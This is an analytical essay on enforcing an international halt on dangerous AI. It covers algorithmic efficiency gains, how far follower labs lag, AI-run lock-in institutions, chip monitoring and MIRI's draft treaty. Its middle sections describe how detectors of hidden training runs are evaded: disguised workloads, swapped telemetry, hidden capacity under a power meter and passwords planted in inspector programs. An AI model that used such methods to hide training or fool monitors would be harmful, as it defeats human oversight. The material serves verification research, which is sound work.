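Rohin Shah, one of their co-authors, argued the point in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He suspected the result came mainly from two models whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew that objection, but he had others. Developers increasingly tune their models to the popular tests, and the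 questions leak into the training data. Newer models also do much of their reasoning while they answer, which uses compute that a count of training operations misses. All of this makes recent models appear to need less compute than they do.

Even so, Shah agreed that 3× a year, an older estimate based on data up to 2023, is too low for catch-up. When the two compared forecasts for the coming year, he expected roughly a 13-fold fall and the author a 20-fold one, so they were much closer than their published figures suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise estimates that the yearly fall is several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A yearly fall of 6× to 20× seems a fair guess, and at that rate the coalition's limit would last one and a half to two and a half years.

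The relevant end of that range depends on when enforcement begins. If governments stop everyone before a dangerous AI exists, a defector has no model to distill and no proof that his method will work, so the lower figure is more relevant. If a company like Karnofsky's Magma builds a dangerous AI and sells access to it, its rivals can use every shortcut, and the catch-up figure applies.

### Whether a ban would slow it

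All these estimates come from years in which companies ran enormous experiments and hired as many researchers as they could. A government enforcing a halt would try to stop both.

Limiting chips alone would slow AI progress by about half. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods would still add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). This supports Yudkowsky's insistence that progress in software would have to stop as well as progress in hardware.

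However, researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a review by a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers couldn't simply discover them in small models and scale them up. If that holds for future advances, a ban on large experiments would also slow the discovery of better methods, and inspectors would not have to monitor all theoretical work.

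Some progress would probably continue anyway. Epoch AI thinks most of the past gains may have come from better training data instead of new algorithms, and a small group can collect and clean data without a large cluster. People who worked at the leading companies would still know their secret methods. And AI systems that the ban left in use could make up for some of the missing researchers.

By the formula, a ban that cut research to a third of its speed would triple the time for a hundredfold fall, from 2.6 years to 7.7 at the 6× rate. To make the limit last fifty years, governments would have to hold improvement below 10 percent a year, which means slowing research almost twentyfold. So a good ban would add years, but the limit would last for generations only if the ban came close to the complete halt that Yudkowsky describes. Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve,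 but they would have more places to inspect each time.

### What efficiency does for the leaders

Pilz and colleagues point out that better methods help everyone, whereas the calculations so far have counted only the help to the defector. They distinguish an access effect, where a given level of performance costs less each year, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys more performance each year.

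If a leader has 1,000 times as much compute as a small company, and methods become six times as efficient every year, the small company can match the leader's present model after ln 1,000 / ln 6, or about 3.9 years. But by then the leader will have made the same efficiency gain and will still have 1,000 times as much compute. In the last section's resource model, efficiency gains available to everyone don't change the careless developers' share of the world's AI resources. In practice, leaders have pulled further ahead by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

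Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the models of a few large developers. Pilz and colleagues want those developers to prepare defenses before the abilities spread, for instance by fixing software flaws that weaker models will later be able to find. They think oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

The performance effect means that defenders need not stand still while the threat grows, but it helps least under a halt. Leaders benefit from it only if they keep building better models, which a halt forbids, while a secret defector still benefits from the access effect. A treaty could let one supervised project continue, but that project would then have to solve alignment. The performance effect therefore supports Karnofsky's strategy of staying ahead with aligned AI, but does little to support a strategy that relies on weak tools.

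The lead may also be less useful than it looks. In some fields, attack is so much easier than defense that the better model doesn't help. The paper's example is a program that predicts how proteins behave, which may not find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker program. In other fields, performance reaches a ceiling and followers catch up, as happened with handwritten digit recognition. If a leader publishes its model's weights or a thief steals them, followers don't have to train their own model.

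### How far behind the followers are

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors could destroy the world two years after the first one could. Nobody can test this directly, but the lag between ordinary models gives some idea.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was six months on a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to exceed the older leader's. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

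The true lag is probably longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and that the leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag about eight months. In cyber capabilities, where the danger is more immediate, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

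Epoch's scores also allow a rough check of the number five. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's index of capabilities. By 20 April 2026, eight and a half months later, five followers had released models that scored at least 150: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose model only just reached it. The scores are uncertain by several points, so a few of the dates when followers caught up could easily change, but only a large error would stretch eight and a half months to two years.

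Followers can match a leading model soon after its release and with much less compute. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142.0 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much. Methods across the whole industry can't have improved eightfold in three months, so some developers are probably much more efficient than others at any given time. If a government set its limit just below the compute used to train the first dangerous model, another developer might already be able to build one well under the limit.

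Yudkowsky's two-year figure therefore looks generous to the defenders, at least in an open market. The lag could be longer under enforcement, because the followers bought or rented chips freely, hired people from their competitors and learned from their competitors' models, and a monitoring regime would interfere with all of that. A high score on a set of tests is also far from the ability to destroy the world, and the remaining abilities may be harder to copy. But a government that waits for a dangerous system before recruiting inspectors would probably have less than a year to get them into place.

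### Institutions that don't wear out

In the first model, enforcement can last indefinitely if the hazard rate falls fast enough. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes institutions that might achieve this.

The three argue that AGI would make it possible to keep an institution faithful to a chosen purpose for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One purpose they mention is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is very close to what a monitoring agency would do for AI.

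1. A computer can store a detailed statement of the purpose, or even whole minds that understand it, and correct copying errors. Copies in many places protect it from any local accident.
2. AGI systems can do all the institution's work, so it no longer depends on human staff with ambitions of their own, who die and hand over to successors.
3. If the systems' goals might drift as they learn, the institution can test them in simulations, reset them to an earlier state, or ask a fresh copy what the original purpose requires. It can also let many slightly different systems vote.
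4. If the institution has uncontested military and economic power at the start, it can build far more loyal AGIs than anyone else has. It can then afford to watch everybody closely enough to prevent a rival.

Voting is one way such a design could reduce the risk. If each of five systems misjudges one case in a hundred, and they err independently, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. That figure depends on independence. Five systems with the same training may all make the same mistake, and the authors claim only that voting removes drift that is effectively random. A 99 percent chance of lasting a million years requires a hazard rate of about one in a hundred million a year, assuming the rate is constant.

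If the argument is right, it answers the claim that restraint can only ever delay, because a ban doesn't have to decay just because all past institutions did. It contradicts Yudkowsky about how long a ban could last, but largely agrees with him about the AI needed to enforce one. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and assumes that somebody has aligned it. It describes alignment as probably possible given enough time and effort, but warns that humans may permanently lose control if nobody manages it and developers keep building stronger systems anyway. It mentions that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough, but doesn't work out how.

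Weak monitoring could still come first, and an aligned AI could take over the monitoring later. The weak regime would then have to last until the AI-run one is ready. That may be some time after the first AGI, because the authors don't claim that stable institutions would be feasible immediately.

An institution that nobody can remove is frightening for other reasons, and the paper says that a badly chosen purpose could make it an existential risk. The paper also allows for a milder form, which is stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. An institution of this kind could enforce a ban on dangerous AI until, say, three quarters of the world's governments voted to lift it. That seems much more acceptable than locking in a whole set of values, although those governments would become the obvious target for anyone who wanted to end the ban.

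The claim is about what could be done, and the report making it discusses only briefly whether anyone would want to do it. Karnofsky, who had relied on similar ideas, was not very confident in them. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case that this may be the most important century, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he could cite only some informal notes by Riedel. The later report fills in much of the reasoning, but no one has run an institution like this for a year, let alone a million years.

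### What the calculations leave out

The hazard formula requires a known rate for each year, but nobody knows the rate. Suppose the true annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The chance of getting through a century is then about 45 percent, because the world would survive about 90 percent of the time at the lower rate and almost never at the higher one. Using the average rate of about 5 percent every year would instead give a chance of less than 1 percent. Each quiet year is also evidence that the rate is low. After ten quiet years, the probability that the rate is 0.1 percent rises from 50 percent to about 74 percent. That inference fails if the rate is climbing, as it would be when the training run shrinks.

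Nobody knows whether the first dangerous AI will take 100,000 chips or ten million, so we also don't know how far above the coalition's limit the shrinking run starts. If it started 100 times larger, the limit would last twice as long at any value of g. Training compute may also become a poorer guide to danger. If a model gets much of its ability from long reasoning after training, a defector could run a permitted model on far more chips.

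A treaty can also end for political reasons, without any defector having won, if a new government withdraws or the members stop paying for inspectors. If there is a 3 percent chance of this each year, half of all such treaties will have ended after about 23 years, however good the inspectors are. Enforcement could also improve with experience, since a project that nearly succeeded would alarm governments and show inspectors what they had missed. A formula that treats q and n as given leaves out both effects. The value of q depends first of all on whether an inspector can recognize a hidden training run.

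## Technical studies of what monitoring can detect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides inspectors' work into checking that known data centers do only what their owners declare and looking for undeclared ones. Researchers have made more progress on the known sites, where they can measure how often a detector is right.

### Sampling the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed the design that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would record a hash of the chip's memory at random moments. A hash is a short code that changes if the data behind it changes, so it can serve as a fingerprint of the part of the model that the chip was training. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample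 of chips, check the serial numbers, look for tampering, and ask the owner for the training record that explains each fingerprint. Repeating a whole run to test its record would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors need a test that takes less, which Shavit lists as an unsolved problem.

They don't have to visit every chip, because one incriminating fingerprint is enough. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year. If the chips are H100s, a common Nvidia model, running at full speed, that is enough for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.314 percent chance of belonging to the secret run. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, the chance that it saved at least one in the past thirty days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. Each inspection therefore has a chance q of about 0.298 percent of finding the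 evidence, and to find it with probability p the inspectors need

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

inspections. For p = 90 percent this is 771 a year, or less than 1 percent of the company's chips.

Detecting a training run the size of GPT-3's, which needs only ten chips for a year, would take about 24,300 inspections, covering nearly a quarter of the company's chips. The number of inspections needed is inversely proportional to the size of the run.

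Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere on Earth would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. But if better methods cut the compute for a dangerous run sixfold in a year, as in the last section's middle estimate, catching one would take about 1,400 inspectors a year later. The stock of chips has also grown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, twice what Shavit assumed.

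AI adds little to the sampling, which needs only random selection and people who can enter the building. The design also has a gap that more inspectors wouldn't close, because chips that train AI can also run climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other work. Until someone finds one, he says, some chips must be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

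### Telling training from other work

Several research groups have since worked on that gap. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. These readings don't expose the model's weights or data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 programs on nine types of chip. Some programs trained models, some ran finished models (inference), and others did unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

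Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. Training stands out partly because of the computation it requires. After the model processes an example, training runs backward through the same calculation to determine how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass.

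Over five rounds, the two then disguised training runs and retrained the classifier to recognize them. Against types of disguise it had never seen, the classifier was right 95.2 percent of the time on average. It did best on runs that used several chips together, detecting at least 99.6 percent of them, because the chips have to exchange data in ways that are hard to hide. It did worst when the evader had a copy of an earlier version and could look for its weaknesses. Those disguises defeated the earlier version up to 94 percent of the time. After the researchers trained a new version on some of those disguises, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the others.

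The classifier is a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees whose outputs are combined by majority vote. It can only classify chip readings and has no ability to take over a data center, so it is passively safe. Very weak AI therefore seems to be enough to recognize training on a chip whose readings haven't been falsified.

Software under the operator's control collects these readings, though, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could replace them with readings from a permitted job. A better classifier would not prevent this, so they clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier, also a random forest,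 sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models missing from its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been about 55 percent accurate.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, with 170 recordings of each. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. They wrote that rule after seeing the disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would detect one that nobody has thought of yet.

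All the disguises slowed training, by a measured 28 to 69 percent. At 69 percent, a run that would have taken three months takes almost ten. A defector could make up for this with spare chips, but would then have more chips to hide. So a detector that sometimes fails can still delay a defector.

Both experiments were small compared with a real data center. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight in one machine. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argued that governments shouldn't rely on AI-assisted verification because the tools didn't exist. Prototypes now exist for this one task, but nobody has shown that they work in a building with 100,000 chips and an uncooperative owner.

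### How much work a power meter can rule out

Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. A power meter outside the chip measures energy, but the energy used per operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so the same reading can correspond to different amounts of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work an operator could hide within this uncertainty.

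Suppose the declared job could honestly take anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy. If it really takes 80, the inspector can't tell whether the other 20 went into the declared job or into something else. In general,

hidden operations ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × declared operations + E] / r_hidden

where r_max and r_min are the most and least energy that a declared operation could take, r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could take, and E is the uncertainty about cooling, idling and other overhead. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

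On Nvidia's A100 chips, the limit came to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so a meter alone can't rule out a hidden workload as large as that full capacity. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, because it combines the worst value of each quantity even if no real program could reach them all together. But the researchers also built a schedule that hid at least 41 percent of capacity. The limit fell to 5.9 percent under the most restrictive conditions they considered, in which inspectors can, for example, rerun the declared work and compare the energy it takes. If these fractions carried over to a site with 10,000 chips, 41 percent would be the work of 4,100 chips, and 5.9 percent the work of 590.

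A more capable AI would need information beyond the energy total to overcome the limit, because many different workloads use exactly the same energy. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier succeeds because it uses rapid changes in the current, but those changes show what kind of work the chip is doing, not how much work the meter missed.

### Six layers at a known site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of evidence, each intended to verify compliance on its own if fully built.

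- Security features inside the chips log what the chips do.
- Network taps intercept the data that chips send each other.
- Sensors measure power and similar quantities, while inspectors rerun samples of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors interview the staff.
- Intelligence agencies gather information of their own.

The layers have different weaknesses. Features inside the chip could give the most complete view, but a state may not trust the chip's supplier. Taps and sensors could be added to chips already in use, though the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. AI could help compare the intercepted traffic with the program the owner declared, but researchers still have to develop this analysis. The layers that depend on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a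 determined state. The report outlines an answer to every difficulty it identifies. Still, according to the report, states could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that monitoring is more promising for data centers than for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Its conclusion about data centers is more persuasive because it rests on pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. For mobile devices, it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed regulation. Large data centers are easier to inspect because they stay in one place.

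### Looking for undeclared sites

Sales records are the obvious place to start. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the special memory these chips need, so governments could track each new chip from the factory onward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, adds that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels.

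Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. They think Epoch AI could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. AI can help find the owners by comparing millions of invoices, customs forms and company reports, but this doesn't work for sales that left no record. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

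Epoch AI looks for data centers by checking satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and it uses AI tools to search permits and other documents for addresses. Its search has covered only the largest sites, which hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI told readers it may never hear of some obscure sites under 100 megawatts (MW), and that these could add up to a lot of computing power. Even a thorough analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the chips inside.

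A site's visibility depends mostly on its size. The table below uses Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the smaller sites. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the first section.

| H100 chips | Power | What someone outside can see | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW with supporting equipment | Power lines, a substation and a large cooling plant | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
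| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or chillers too large for the building | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10²³ |

Joshua Clymer built a classifier to spot data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample is tiny, and a government with better images might do better. But sharper images and a smarter AI won't help if a small data center looks exactly like a supermarket from above.

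General-purpose AI models have also had trouble identifying objects in satellite images. Innodata's *AI Aircraft Detection from Space*, which reports the company's own research, describes a test of nine models on 300 satellite images of aircraft. The best model counted the aircraft with nearly 88 percent accuracy but sorted them into seven types with only about 55 percent accuracy. None of the models had special training for the task, and newer ones have since replaced them, so today's models would probably do better. The results still suggest that a model may detect a large building more reliably than it can identify the building's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one complementary layer of verification.

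Electricity use can also help detect the same large sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a data center draws power steadily day and night, while most offices don't. An AI that reads utility records could pick out the steady users, but these would also include smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified. A state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note in their survey that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more power than 100,000 H100s need.

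The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, in five years a 1 MW site will have about as much computing power as a 10 MW site has today, and satellites will no longer be able to detect a site with that much computing power, even if training methods don't improve.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the inspection of known sites does. They can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner tries hard to conceal them. But their analysis relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more. If governments track every new chip from the start of a treaty, the hidden stock can't grow, and inspectors can keep looking for the same chips for years.

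The chance that an informant exposes a secret project depends on how many people know about it, and less directly on the size of its building. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people it is 18 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says that success in hiding a project depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. AI could sort thousands of tips and look for contradictions between interviews, but it can't make a frightened engineer talk. It could also make tips less likely, because a project that uses AI to do its research needs fewer people who might report it.

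### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose governments ban all training at 10,000 data centers but allow them to run finished models, and five of the centers train in secret. That count is at the lower end of an estimate of how many data centers worldwide use more than 0.1 MW. Suppose also that inspectors get one verdict per site from a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates.

The detector will flag about 4.9 of the five violators (5 × 0.989). It will also flag about 306 of the 9,995 innocent sites (9,995 × 0.0306). Only 4.9 of the 311 alarms are real, or 1.6 percent, although the detector is right about 97 percent of the time. The general formula is

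P(violation | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of sites that cheat, d is the chance of detecting a cheat, and f is the chance of a false alarm. When cheating is rare, f matters much more than d.

If an independent test with the same error rates checked the 311 flagged sites, about nine false alarms would remain beside the five real ones. But the two tests probably wouldn't be independent, because a program that looks like training in one test will look like it in the next. A different kind of evidence, such as a visit, would be much more useful. An agency with a few hundred inspectors could visit 311 sites, but not every day, so it would either combine many readings before raising an alarm or demand stronger evidence for each alarm, which lowers f but also d.

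That is good enough if an alarm leads only to a visit, but not if it leads to sabotage. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. An American attack based on that mistake could start a war over an ordinary business project.

The example also makes two assumptions that favor the detector. The first is that nobody disguises their training. If all five violators used the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier handled worst, the classifier would flag about two of them. The second is that all training at these sites is illegal. Most proposals allow some training, and the classifier can't distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones, so it would flag lawful projects as well. Inspectors would then have to check each alarm against the owner's declarations, which would still require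 the records and reruns that Shavit proposed.

### Small runs and new ideas

The strictest of four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed in the table, a site with 1,000 H100s would pass that limit in about 29 days. In less than four months, it could do as much computation as it took to train the DeepSeek model that matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So at today's level of efficiency, a serious training run can already take place in a building that satellites can't reliably distinguish from a supermarket. Unless the chips come from a tracked supply, inspectors have to rely on sales records and informants to find it.

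A developer might instead divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large run. According to Rahman and Tajdari, finding such a run depends on each company being able to recognize training on its own chips, and their results suggest that companies often could. Someone would then have to combine the companies' reports. AI could help with that, but not with chips that nobody monitors. Shavit leaves out runs on consumer hardware because enforcing rules there would mean policing what people do on their personal computers, which he considers unacceptable.

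A trained model is even harder to control. Shavit warns that people can copy the weights without anyone noticing and run them on consumer chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an earlier survey, covers only unauthorized development and leaves unauthorized use to future work.

Research on algorithms leaves the fewest traces. Satellites can't see it, and the code for a better training method may look like any other code. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released in January 2025 and cost much less to develop than comparable American models. It surprised senior American officials, apparently because the intelligence agencies had watched chips and data centers more closely than methods. AI could read every published paper and track which researchers change jobs or stop publishing, but this would provide hints at best. Researchers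 also have to test their ideas on chips, and the evidence in the last section suggests that the biggest advances needed large tests. But inspectors would have to look for runs much smaller than those the treaty forbids to find the smaller tests.

### An inspector that either side might have corrupted

A government can't rely on a detector if it suspects its rival of tampering with it, however well the detector performs in tests. Rahman and Tajdari say that a chip's owner must be unable to alter the readings, replace them on the way to the inspector, or substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference. No existing hardware guarantees all this. Shavit worried about tampering at an earlier stage, when the chip's manufacturer and owner might agree to build in a hidden way to switch off the logs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing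 and memory measurements that might still be useful when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy, and reports that they reveal meaningful patterns of use.

If both sides examine the detector until they are satisfied with it, both will have a copy, which is the situation in which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst. A dishonest government could use the examination to find the detector's weaknesses.

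For power readings and similar data, the rivals could avoid the dilemma by agreeing only on the meter and each running its own secret classifier on the same signed readings. A hidden flaw in the American classifier then couldn't mislead the Chinese inspectors. A government might still invent an alarm as a pretext for entering a rival's data center, but a fixed number of visits per year would limit this. The classifiers are also cheap enough for every member of a treaty to have its own.

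The meter's physical readings could still reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A government might therefore refuse to share measurements taken ten million times a second but accept less frequent ones. A compromise may be possible, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still nearly 95 percent accurate at about a 256th of its original sampling rate. Even that rate, though, is far above one reading a second.

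This arrangement doesn't work when the inspector has to read the model itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that a scheme suitable for traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets. Neither government will give its weights to the other's classifier, so they need a joint inspector like the one described in the first section, which reads everything and reveals only a verdict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using small computer clusters that both sides can physically guard, and chips whose published designs both sides can compare with scans of the finished hardware. These measures could convince a government that the agreed program ran on hardware that nobody had tampered with.

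The program could still contain a hidden password. Testing it on models that both sides know break the rules would probably not reveal the password, because the tester would have to guess it. Passwords are harder to rule out when the inspection task is complex enough to need a large model, since nobody can read a large model's weights the way an engineer can read a small set of decision trees. Rivals could therefore trust AI to detect a training run sooner than they could trust it to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous.

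## Monitored halts and mutual deterrence as alternatives

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, now proposes a treaty that would depend on inspectors to do much of the monitoring. Under a rival proposal, which starts without a treaty, states would spy on each other's AI projects and sabotage any that came too close to dominance. Both proposals rely on monitoring that could begin before a powerful aligned AI exists.

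### How MIRI came to propose a halt

MIRI was founded in 2000 and began with technical alignment research. It started shifting toward policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, explain that MIRI is worried because people are on course to build advanced AI before anyone knows how to give it goals compatible with human survival. Their research agenda describes four ways governments might respond.

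In "Off Switch and Halt", governments build the technical and legal means to stop AI development on demand, and later use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies build AI with little interference. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the level of each danger in the four scenarios. They use "bad lock-in" to mean harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

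| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgments and favor the scenario MIRI prefers. The researchers presumably gave war a low rating in the top row because they assumed the great powers had agreed to the halt, but getting that agreement is the hardest part.

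The US National Project is the closest of the four to a pivotal act, because the government has to turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. Less than three years after *AGI Ruin*, researchers at MIRI were advising against a government version of the pivotal act Yudkowsky had said the world needed. One of their reasons was that the project might lose control of the AI it builds, a danger Yudkowsky had also warned about.

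Barnett and Scher separate the off switch from the halt partly for political reasons. Someone who doubts a halt is necessary may still agree that governments should be able to order one, and the same equipment would help against terrorists who want to use AI. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the scenario's drawbacks, presumably because a halt has to end somehow.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. Two months later MIRI's technical governance team published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The team argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, because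 such a risk would be unacceptable in any other field. Readers can accept this argument without sharing the book's certainty.

### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft agreement defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce one, so the agreement limits training compute.

| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
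|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and only listed methods are legal | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine | More than 2 years |

The last column shows why the limit on chips is needed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, and governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them under monitoring. A group that kept sixteen chips at home could reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. The team expects clusters this small to be hard to find, and chose sixteen partly because a lower number would be even harder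 to enforce.

The upper limit is slightly below what developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The treaty would therefore hold AI at roughly its current level.

Better training methods would undo this, even if the compute required falls only threefold each year, as the team assumes. That rate is on the low side of recent estimates. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways of spreading a training run over unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

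To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. An intelligence agency could plausibly track that many people. But the team admits that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers, who would be much harder to notice. If methods improve despite the ban, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately lower the compute limits for thirty days. Keeping them lower after that requires the agreement of both the United States and China.

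### Who enforces it

These two countries initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. When one member state suspects another, the suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can order up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions.

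Since the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still act, because the draft treaty allows any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker has to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council judges afterwards whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

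A country may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it has to surrender or disable its chip clusters as it leaves. The other members can still attack it later if it starts to build a superintelligence.

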